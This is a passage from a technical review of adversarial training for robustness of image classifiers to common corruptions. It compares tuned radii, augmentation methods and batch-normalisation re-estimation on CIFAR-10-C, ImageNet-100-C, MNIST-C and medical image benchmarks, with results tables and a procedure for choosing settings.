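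A third released model was an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, which are single changes that each work on many images. Its corruption accuracy was slightly higher than an ordinary AlexNet's, at 22.2% compared with 21.1%. The pattern across corruptions resembles that on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose by more than eight points on each kind of noise and by 14 on pixelation, but fell by 14 on fog and 10 on contrast. When the three noise corruptions are excluded, the adversarially trained model's average accuracy is lower than the ordinary model's, at 23.1% compared with 23.9%.

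### The tuned result on ImageNet-100

Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100 because searching for the best settings on all 1,000 classes would have taken too much computation. They took every tenth class in the order of WordNet, the dictionary of concepts that ImageNet uses for its labels. They again used a ResNet-18 and trained it for 100 epochs, cutting the learning rate after epochs 33 and 66.

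| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-100-C accuracy | Change from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% | – |
| L-infinity adversarial | 86.5% | 47.7% | +0.2 points |
| L2 adversarial | 86.3% | 48.4% | +0.9 |
| RLAT | 86.5% | 48.8% | +1.3 |
| Fast PAT | 71.5% | 45.2% | −2.3 |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 86.4% | 46.7% | −0.8 |
| Gaussian noise on half | 83.8% | 55.2% | +7.7 |
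| AugMix | 86.7% | 52.3% | +4.8 |
| Stylised images | 86.6% | 53.7% | +6.2 |
| Adversarial noise training | 85.9% | 57.7% | +10.2 |

The row for stylised images refers to training partly on pictures whose textures an algorithm has replaced with those of paintings. Adversarial noise training, from Rusak and colleagues, uses a second network to generate the random noise that most confuses the classifier. This noise partly overlaps with the benchmark's Gaussian noise. The Fast PAT result isn't directly comparable, because it comes from a larger network that its developers had trained at a radius they chose.

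L2 training again does slightly better than L-infinity training, and RLAT slightly better than either, but all three gains are small. The test has only 50 original photographs per class, and the paper doesn't report variation between random seeds on this dataset. Training with Gaussian noise on all images worked best at σ = 0.001, a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 8-bit levels, but its accuracy was still 0.8 points below that of ordinary training. Kireev and colleagues attribute this drop to σ-overfitting. If it instead comes from chance differences between training runs, the 0.9-point gain from L2 training could be due to chance too.

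The same networks differ little in accuracy on other kinds of unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, ordinary, L-infinity and L2 training all scored 33.2%. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs selected for their difficulty, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 5.9% to 5.5% for L2 and 5.0% for L-infinity. On stylised images it raised accuracy from 16.6% to 17.7% and 18.1%. Kireev and colleagues chose these networks for their accuracy on ImageNet-100-C, so tuning the radius to each of the other tests might raise accuracy slightly.

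### Scaling the radius with image size

An L2 radius means something different on a larger image, because the same total change is spread over more pixels. Let n be the number of pixel values. To keep the average change per value constant, the radius must grow with √n:

$$\varepsilon_{224}=\varepsilon_{32}\sqrt{\frac{224\times224\times3}{32\times32\times3}}=7\,\varepsilon_{32}$$

The best L2 radius on CIFAR-10, 0.1, corresponds to 0.70 on ImageNet-100. Kireev and colleagues tried only 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on ImageNet-100. The largest of these corresponds to less than 0.03 on CIFAR-10, so they may not have tried large enough radii.

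They report extending each grid until the best value was no longer at its end, except for the σ = 0.001 result for Gaussian noise. The L2 grid is consistent with this, since the best radius was 0.05 and they tried two larger ones. But a peak inside the grid doesn't rule out a higher one beyond it, especially when the differences in accuracy are so small.

The L-infinity search is more informative, because an L-infinity radius limits the change to each pixel value and needs no conversion for image size. The search covered 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, in units of 1/255. The scaled L2 radius of 0.70 corresponds to 0.46/255 in L-infinity, which is close to the tested value of 0.5/255. A radius of 0.05/255 did better than both 0.5/255 and 1/255, the best radius on CIFAR-10.

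| Dataset and norm | Best radius | L2 length of a full change | Average change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.46/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 1/255 | 0.22 | 1/255 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03/255 |
| ImageNet-100, L-infinity | 0.05/255 | 0.08 | 0.05/255 |

On CIFAR-10, the two norms gave nearly the same accuracy at lengths of 0.20 and 0.22. If they also behave alike on larger images, an L2 radius of 0.70 would not have helped. The gap in the L2 grid is therefore unlikely to explain the small gain, but only a test at radii around 0.70 could show whether it does.

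Keeping the change per pixel constant may also be the wrong rule. How much a small attack raises the loss depends on the gradient's L2 norm for L2 attacks and on its L1 norm for L-infinity attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, in typical networks, each gradient entry shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the input size, so the L2 norm stays the same while the L1 norm grows with √n. To raise the loss by the same amount on an image seven times as wide and tall, the L2 radius should then stay the same and the L-infinity radius should shrink sevenfold.

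This second rule predicts best radii of 0.1 for L2 and 0.14/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet-100. The measured values are half and a third of these, respectively. Keeping the change per pixel constant predicts 0.70 and 1/255, which are 14 and 20 times too large. The second rule is much closer, but the search results don't establish it, because the best radius on ImageNet-100 was identified from very small differences in results.

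### Stronger noise in the larger benchmark

The corruptions differ between the benchmarks. The standard deviation of the Gaussian noise ranges from 0.08 to 0.38 in ImageNet-C and from 0.04 to 0.10 in CIFAR-10-C.

By the half-space formula, moving the decision boundary from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 prevents about six in seven errors in the strongest CIFAR-10-C noise (σ = 0.10). In the strongest ImageNet-C noise (σ = 0.38), the same move prevents only about one in four, reducing the error rate from 39.6% to 29.9%. The boundary would have to be nearly four times as far away to give the same error rate in the ImageNet-C noise as in the CIFAR-10-C noise.

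This can explain a small gain on noise, but not why the best radius is smaller than on CIFAR-10. A larger radius should give more protection, so the harm it does must grow faster than the benefit. In the released ImageNet models, the losses appear to be in clean accuracy and especially in accuracy on fog and contrast.

The same limit doesn't apply to random noise. The best σ for noise added to half the images rose from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 0.5 on ImageNet-100, while the best L2 attack radius fell from 0.1 to 0.05. Noise training gained 7.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Some of this gain comes from testing on the kind of noise used in training. For full ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues report averages with and without the noise corruptions.

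| ResNet-50 on full ImageNet-C | All fifteen | Twelve without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise on half, σ = 0.5 | 49.4% | 47.1% |

On ImageNet, noise training still gained 4.8 points when the noise corruptions were excluded. On CIFAR-10, it had practically tied with L2 adversarial training on the twelve remaining corruptions. Noise training therefore probably has a real advantage on ImageNet, though no experiment compares the two methods on the same network with noise excluded. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet, and got worse results when they started from random weights and trained with noise.

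Mixing in clean images raised accuracy by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.5 points on ImageNet-100, where the noise strength was tuned separately for training with and without clean images. But it didn't remove σ-overfitting completely. When Kireev and colleagues tested the ImageNet-100 network at different noise strengths, its loss peaked near σ = 0.2, at about 1.6 times its value at σ = 0.45. The network trained with L2 attacks showed no such peak, and its loss in weak noise was slightly lower than that of the ordinary network.

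### Larger networks and more data

The ImageNet-100 result comes from one small network, so it may not apply to larger ones. AdvProp improved ImageNet-C scores on all eight EfficientNets. Adversarial images can therefore help on full ImageNet, even at radii well above those that worked best on ImageNet-100.

A clean test of the radius on full ImageNet needs networks that differ only in their training. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) assembles 48 such ResNet-50 networks, all trained without outside data, including some trained with PGD at increasing L2 and L-infinity radii. Their shared architecture avoids the differences that complicate the comparisons with the wide ResNet-50 and with the ResNet-152 and its denoising layers. Comparing neighbouring radii could also separate a benefit on noise from the loss of clean accuracy, which is impossible with a single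 released model.

Many current networks are even larger and were trained on far more images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The study altered test images in six ways, including the ImageNet-C corruptions, and measured the share of each model's correctly classified images that it misclassified after the change.

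Across models, the failure rate was 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training images. Because larger models usually have larger training sets, Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together, which gave estimates of 12.5 points for model size and only 0.5 for data. Some models did much better than expected from the amount of training data alone. The best, the largest DINOv2 model, was trained on 142 million selected images and had an average failure rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate.

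For comparison, Zimmerli and colleagues' approximate formula for the failure rate is

$$\text{failure rate}\approx\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corrupted}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where A is accuracy. Applied to the results of Kireev and colleagues, it gives a fall from 45.2% to 43.9% with L2 training on ImageNet-100, and from 21.6% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10. The benefit of a tuned radius on ImageNet-100 is therefore small next to the differences associated with model size. The comparison is loose, because Zimmerli and colleagues average over six kinds of change and their models also differ in architecture and training method.

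Their study doesn't show whether small-radius training would make a large model any more robust. They fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on images with coloured geometric shapes drawn over them, and these changes were not limited by a norm ball. The networks generalised to new shapes and arrangements but not to new colours. As with the choice of radius, the benefit depended on how closely the changes in training matched those in the test.

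### Handwritten digits

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on corrupted images when the images are small and there are few classes. Rusak and colleagues tested released networks on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, and compared each with an ordinary network of the same design.

| Test | Ordinary | L-infinity adversarial | Ordinary, second design | L2 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
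| Clean | 99.1% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| All 15 MNIST-C corruptions | 86.9% | 75.6% | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Impulse noise | 96% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Brightness | 88% | 27% | 95% | 72% |
| Stripe | 88% | 40% | 89% | 92% |
| Fog | 50% | 63% | 79% | 64% |

The L-infinity network, from Mądry and colleagues, lost 11.3 points on average, though its clean accuracy barely fell. Most of the loss came from impulse noise, brightness and stripes, which can push many background pixels across the threshold that the network seems to apply. The L2 network lost only 2.8 points, but the two networks differ in radius and design as well as norm.

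Fog is an exception to the pattern on photographs, since the L-infinity network gained 13 points on it. Which corruptions reduce accuracy therefore depends partly on the images and on what training has made the network insensitive to. A network trained with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) on half of the images did better than any of these networks, reaching 92.4% on MNIST-C and 99.3% on clean images.

### Medical images

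The largest gains outside CIFAR-10 are on medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained wide residual networks on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images including tissue samples, X-rays, ultrasound and scans. They resized all images to 32 × 32 pixels, as in CIFAR-10, and tested the networks on the corrupted versions in MedMNIST-C.

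For adversarial training they used ten-step PGD with an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and a loss called TRADES:

$$\ell(x)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f gives the network's class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much an attack changes them. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises predictions that an attack can shift. Mouton and colleagues set the weight β to 5.

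Corruption accuracy rose by 8 to 33 points on four of the five datasets, but not on the chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points on all five. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, for the tissue samples in PathMNIST and the retinal scans in OctMNIST.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
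| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The ordinary networks had a lot of room for improvement. OctMNIST has four classes, so the 27.7% accuracy there is barely better than guessing. The adversarially trained networks also lost far more accuracy on clean images than the ResNet-18 did at its best radius on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 37% of PathMNIST images, or about 24% of OctMNIST images, were corrupted in this way.

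Mouton and colleagues attribute the gains to the kind of features the networks learn. They distinguish robust features, which still indicate the right class after a small attack, from nonrobust features, which an attack can change to indicate another class. To isolate the nonrobust features, they altered each training image with a small attack until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the image with that class and trained a new network on the altered images. These images look mislabelled to a person because their visible content still belongs to the original class.

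The new network nevertheless classified 59.2% of the original PathMNIST test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so nonrobust features carry information about the class. On corrupted images, networks trained only on these features generally lost most of their accuracy, much as ordinary networks did. This supports the idea that adversarial training helps by making a network depend less on features that corruption destroys. It also explains the loss of accuracy on clean images, where those features are useful.

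The experiment doesn't identify the best radius for medical images. Mouton and colleagues repeated the training at 8/255 and found slightly lower clean accuracy, but they didn't compare the two radii on corrupted images or try any below 4/255. They also say that augmentation aimed at the corruptions could narrow the gap, but they didn't train a network with it. A smaller radius might keep most of the gain while losing less clean accuracy, as it does on CIFAR-10, or it might leave the network too dependent on nonrobust features.

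## Choosing the norm, radius and schedule

The best radius depends on the images, the corruptions and the rest of the training recipe, so each new task needs its own search. A basic search has six steps:

1. List the corruptions the network will meet, estimate how common each one is, and set a minimum for clean accuracy.
2. Fix the rest of the recipe: augmentation, number of attack steps and length of training.
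3. Train one network without adversarial training and one at each of several L2 radii, starting far below the security radii and multiplying by a constant factor each time.
4. Score every network on validation corruptions and discard those below the minimum clean accuracy. If the best radius is at the end of the grid, extend the grid.
5. Repeat the leading settings with several random seeds.
6. Test the chosen network once, on images that played no part in the choice.

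L2 is the norm to try first because it matched or beat L-infinity in every tuned comparison on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C. A second search over L-infinity radii is worthwhile only if computing time is left over. A constant radius is a reasonable default for a network trained from scratch. When fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained network, raising the radius gradually is safer, because a constant radius can ruin clean accuracy. Saving the network at intervals and scoring each copy on the validation corruptions would also show when to stop.

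### Weighting the corruptions

The score to maximise is the accuracy the user expects in practice:

$$S(\varepsilon)=(1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}}(\varepsilon)+p\sum_{c} w_c\,A_c(\varepsilon),\qquad A_{\text{clean}}(\varepsilon)\ge F$$

Here p is the share of images that are corrupted, w_c is the share of corrupted images that have corruption c, A_c is the accuracy on images with corruption c, and F is the minimum clean accuracy. The benchmark average is the special case where every image is corrupted and all 15 corruptions are equally common.

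Whether adversarial training is worth using depends on p, the share of images that are corrupted. On CIFAR-10, L2 training at radius 0.1 lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on clean images and raised it by 8.8 points on corrupted ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of images are corrupted. If all the corruptions are as mild as severity 1, where the gain was 3.5 points, the threshold is 30%.

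A minimum clean accuracy is useful when p is uncertain or when mistakes on clean images are especially harmful. A minimum of 94% would rule out L2 training at 0.1 (93.6%) and L-infinity training at 1/255 (93.3%), but not AdvProp (94.7%). Checking whether a model meets the minimum requires enough test images, because at 94% accuracy the standard error is about 0.24 points with 10,000 images and 0.75 points with 1,000.

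The weights w_c can change which radius is best. The next table averages the CIFAR-10-C results of Kireev and colleagues within each of the benchmark's four corruption groups, using 82.8% as the ordinary network's accuracy on snow.

| Group | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 52.9% | 63.0% | 74.7% | 81.6% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 0.2 |
| Blur | 74.8% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 82.0% | 0.2 |
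| Weather | 86.3% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 83.2% | 77.0% | 0.01 |
| Digital | 79.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 76.5% | 0.05 |

The best radius is 0.1 if all 15 corruptions count equally. On snow, frost, fog and brightness alone, that radius is half a point worse than no adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues' statement that L2 training improves every group of corruptions is therefore false at 0.1, though it would be true at 0.05.

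The best radius for weather, 0.01, is the smallest one tested. Ordinary training provides the result at radius 0, so the peak is somewhere between 0 and 0.05, and the next runs should fill in that range, for instance at 0.005 and 0.02. The gain is about one point, so repeated runs are also needed to confirm it.

Whether adversarial training helps on weather corruptions depends largely on how common fog is. At a radius of 0.1, it lowers accuracy by 11.0 points on fog and raises it by an average of 2.9 points on the other three weather corruptions, so it improves overall accuracy on weather images only if fog makes up less than about 21% of them. At 0.05 the limit is 31%, and at 0.01 it is about half. A smaller radius is therefore the safer choice for a user who can't estimate how common fog will be.

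Readers can try their own weights for the corruptions and severities before training anything, using the results for each corruption and severity in Kireev and colleagues' code repository. The repository also contains the trained networks.

### Spacing the radii and repeating runs

Spacing the radii by a constant factor suits this problem because the plausible values cover a wide range. The grid 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, in which each radius is about √10 times the last, covers a hundredfold range in five runs. On CIFAR-10, five runs would take about 6.5 hours on one V100 GPU.

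A grid this coarse loses little accuracy. In the worst case, the peak at 0.1 would lie midway between grid points at about 0.056 and 0.18. Because accuracy is nearly flat between 0.1 and 0.2, a network trained at 0.18 would probably be about 0.3 points below the peak. A finer grid around the best value can recover most of that loss.

For 224 × 224 pixel images, the L2 grid should start at 0.01 or lower, because the best radius on ImageNet-100 was 0.05. It should also extend past 0.7, which is the CIFAR-10 result scaled to keep the average change per pixel value the same.

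The number of seeds depends on the size of the difference to be resolved. If single runs vary with a standard deviation s, the difference between the averages of two settings, each trained with k seeds, has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/k}$$

If the standard deviation between seeds is s = 0.2 points, as measured for RLAT, then with four seeds per setting a 0.3-point difference is about twice its standard error. Detecting a 0.1-point difference, such as the one between radii of 0.1 and 0.15, equally well would take 32 seeds per setting. That isn't worth the computation, so it is simpler to use the smaller radius, which should reduce clean accuracy less. The final accuracy should be measured in new runs, since the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

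### Choosing on held-out corruptions

The validation corruptions should differ from those in the final test. When Kireev and colleagues chose their settings again using the benchmark's four extra corruptions, the best setting changed in only one case. It did not change for either norm on CIFAR-10.

This is a weak test, because some of the extra corruptions closely resemble the main ones. Speckle noise changes individual pixels at random, like Gaussian and shot noise, and Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur. None of the four extra corruptions fades an image as fog and low contrast do. On CIFAR-10, choosing the radius using the extra corruptions gives 0.1, which is wrong for the weather user.

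Leaving out a whole group of corruptions is a harder test. The radius in the next table is the one with the highest average accuracy over the corruptions in three groups, and the accuracies shown are for the fourth group. All the figures come from the L2 sweep by Kireev and colleagues.

| Group left out | Radius chosen on the others | Accuracy on the group | Best possible in the sweep | Ordinary training |
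|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.08 | 79.8% | 83.4% | 52.9% |
| Blur | 0.1 | 83.2% | 83.9% | 74.8% |
| Digital | 0.15 | 82.1% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| Weather | 0.15 | 84.5% | 87.3% | 86.3% |

The choice transfers well enough to beat ordinary training on noise, blur and digital corruptions, but not on weather. Tuning the radius without any weather images would produce a network that scores 1.8 points below one with no adversarial training. The validation set therefore needs at least one corruption that resembles each important kind of damage expected in use, especially fog or low contrast.

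*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) provides more varied test sets. The CIFAR-10 set has ten other corruptions: blue noise, brown noise, checkerboards, circular motion blur, sparkles, inverse sparkles, lines, ripples, a pinch-and-twirl distortion and chromatic aberration (coloured fringes from a lens). The ImageNet set includes plasma noise, Perlin noise and the refraction of light through water. Brown noise has most of its energy at low frequencies, so it tests a part of the spectrum that speckle noise and Gaussian blur mostly miss. But fog-like noise and real fog can give opposite results, so a small set of real foggy photographs would be better evidence.

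The photographs and corruptions used for validation should both differ from those in the final test. The extra corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are applied to the same test photographs as the main 15. Corrupting held-out training images avoids this overlap.

### When augmentation should come first

On CIFAR-10, AugMix alone did better than the best adversarial training and barely reduced clean accuracy. The table shows Kireev and colleagues' results for the ResNet-18.

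| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| L2 adversarial, 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| AugMix and L2 adversarial | – | 88.3% |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8% | 88.5% |
| AugMix with consistency term | – | 88.6% |
| AugMix with consistency term and L2 adversarial | – | 89.0% |

Augmentation should therefore come first wherever a suitable kind exists, and adversarial training can then be added. Adversarial training helps less as the augmentation gets stronger. L2 training gained 8.8 points with only flips and crops, 1.4 on top of AugMix, and 0.4 on top of AugMix with its consistency term. If runs vary by 0.2 points, a 0.4-point difference between two single runs could be chance.

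Adding RLAT to AugMix improved accuracy at every severity, by 0.9 points at the mildest and 2.3 at severity 4, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. The combination also meets the 94% minimum for clean accuracy, which L2 training alone did not.

On ImageNet-100-C, Kireev and colleagues added RLAT to three kinds of augmentation and searched for the radius again each time.

| Augmentation | Without RLAT | With RLAT | Gain | Best RLAT radius |
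|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 47.5% | 48.8% | +1.3 points | 0.02 |
| AugMix, no consistency term | 52.3% | 54.8% | +2.5 | 0.05 |
| Stylised images | 53.7% | 54.3% | +0.6 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial noise training | 57.7% | 58.3% | +0.6 | 0.02 |

Clean accuracy changed by 0.1 points or less, except with adversarial noise training, where it fell by 0.6. The choice of augmentation mattered much more than adding RLAT.

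The best radius more than doubled with AugMix and halved with stylised images, so a radius tuned without augmentation needs retuning when augmentation is added. Augmentation probably has two opposing effects on the best radius. It already prevents some of the errors that a larger radius would prevent, which favours a smaller one. But it may also protect accuracy on clean images or on fog, which lets the network tolerate a larger one. The gains are small, so chance may account for part of the shifts. Small gains also make the new best radius harder to find, so a search with augmentation needs more seeds than one without it.

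If the corruption is known in advance, the most direct augmentation is the corruption itself. Benchmark rules forbid this, but a deployed system can use it. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, trained a small ResNet-20 on individual CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 3. Accuracy rose from 33.4% to 87.6% on Gaussian noise, from 65.9% to 90.4% on motion blur, and from 80.6% to 91.6% on contrast. Training on one corruption may lower accuracy on another, as noise training does on fog, so the training set should include every expected corruption as well as clean images.

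### Users who also face attacks

Some users also need accuracy under attack, so their search must meet a second minimum, for adversarial accuracy at a stated norm and radius. The best radius for corruptions usually won't meet it, because training gives little protection against perturbations larger than the training radius. Corruption accuracy falls as the radius grows past its best value, so it makes sense to start near the attack's radius and look for the smallest training radius that gives enough protection.

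How much security against adversarial attacks conflicts with robustness to corruptions depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, training at the L2 radius used for security keeps about half of the average gain on corrupted images, while training at the L-infinity security radius keeps none. A user concerned with weather corruptions would lose 9.3 points even at the L2 radius. At these larger radii, the search also needs a multi-step attack for testing and a check for robust overfitting.

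Other training methods may ease the conflict. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian et al., 2022) replaces the norm ball with image-to-image networks. Its method, AdversarialAugment, adjusts the networks' parameters to generate corrupted images that are hard for the classifier. It improved on the best earlier results on CIFAR-10-C and raised accuracy under norm-bounded attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution* (Croce, 2023) studies model soups, which average the parameters of several trained networks. In principle, a user could blend a network trained at a small radius with one trained at a large radius and choose the proportions using validation images, which would take less compute than training at many radii in between.

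### Re-estimating batch normalisation on corrupted images

A user who receives many images with the same corruption, such as those from a camera in steady rain, can improve an already trained network without labels or further training by recomputing the batch normalisation mean and variance on those images. At test time, batch normalisation normally uses values stored from training, which no longer fit when a corruption shifts the network's internal features.

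Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, combine the stored and new values:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\sigma^2_{\text{test}}$$

Here n is the number of corrupted images, and N sets how much weight the training values keep. With N = 16 and n = 8, the corrupted images get one-third of the weight. When n is below 32, the researchers suggest an N between 8 and 128, and they chose N on the four held-out corruptions. With N = 0, which discards the training values, a ResNet-50 needed about eight images to improve on its unadapted result and 16 to 32 to get nearly the full benefit. Full adaptation raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%, and an AugMix network's from 48.3% to 59.8%.

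This changes the comparison between ordinary and adversarial training. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*, Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) adapted three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

| Training | Clean, stored values | Clean, re-estimated | ImageNet-C, stored values | ImageNet-C, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 74.4% | 39.0% | 49.0% |
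| L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.8% | 60.8% | 32.2% | 51.7% |
| L2, 3 | 59.8% | 58.3% | 31.3% | 50.3% |

The ordinary network was the most accurate of the three on corrupted images with stored normalisation values, but the least accurate with re-estimated ones. The change was largest for noise. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, all three networks scored below 1% with stored values. Re-estimation raised the ordinary network to 7.7%, the L-infinity network to 44.9% and the L2 network to 47.3%. Adversarial training at security radii had therefore made the networks much more robust to noise on ImageNet too, but mismatched normalisation had hidden the improvement.

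The reversal does not justify using a security radius when corruptions are the only concern. The L-infinity network was 2.7 points more accurate on corrupted images but 13.6 points less accurate on clean ones, so it would be more accurate overall only if more than four-fifths of images were corrupted. The adapted AugMix network of Schneider and colleagues was also about eight points more accurate on ImageNet-C.

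The reversal also does not occur everywhere. Benz and colleagues re-estimated the values from 32 images. On ImageNet-C, a network trained at an L2 radius of 3 rose from 31.1% to 46.9% but stayed below the ordinary ResNet-50, which rose from 39.2% to 48.7%. On CIFAR-10-C, the order changed in the opposite direction. An ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 74.0% to 83.1% and overtook one trained at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, which rose from 79.2% to 82.3%.

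A user who plans to re-estimate the values should therefore also do so during the radius search, since the best radius may differ. None of these three studies adapted a network trained at a small radius such as 0.1, so it is unclear how much of the small-radius gain would remain. Little of it may remain on CIFAR-10, where re-estimation alone raised an ordinary ResNet-18 from 73.9% to 84.3%, about as much as the best adversarial training does.

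Re-estimation can also reduce accuracy. When Benz and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-20, it slightly lowered average accuracy on elastic transformation, JPEG, snow, fog and brightness. At severity 3, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 82.6% on brightness and from 76.7% to 70.4% on snow, so the weather user has reason to test it before relying on it. Schneider and colleagues found no benefit for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion images, and the largest of these got slightly worse.

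Evidence is mixed on whether re-estimating the normalisation values helps against attacks. Benz and colleagues found that re-estimating them on adversarial examples reduced robustness to those examples. Nandy and colleagues measured an increase in robustness from 34.2% to 41.1% for the L-infinity network and from 35.4% to 37.0% for the L2 network. But a network whose normalisation changes with every batch is harder to attack properly. Nandy and colleagues approximated it with ten fixed versions, and a stronger attack might remove the gain.

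All of this assumes that the images in a batch share a corruption. For mixed images, *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) uses a small network to identify the corruption from an image's Fourier spectrum, then loads values stored for that type. This raised a ResNet-50 from 38.1% to 42.4% on ImageNet-C, less than half the gain from adapting to a batch with one known corruption. The method also needs stored values for every type of corruption it is meant to handle.
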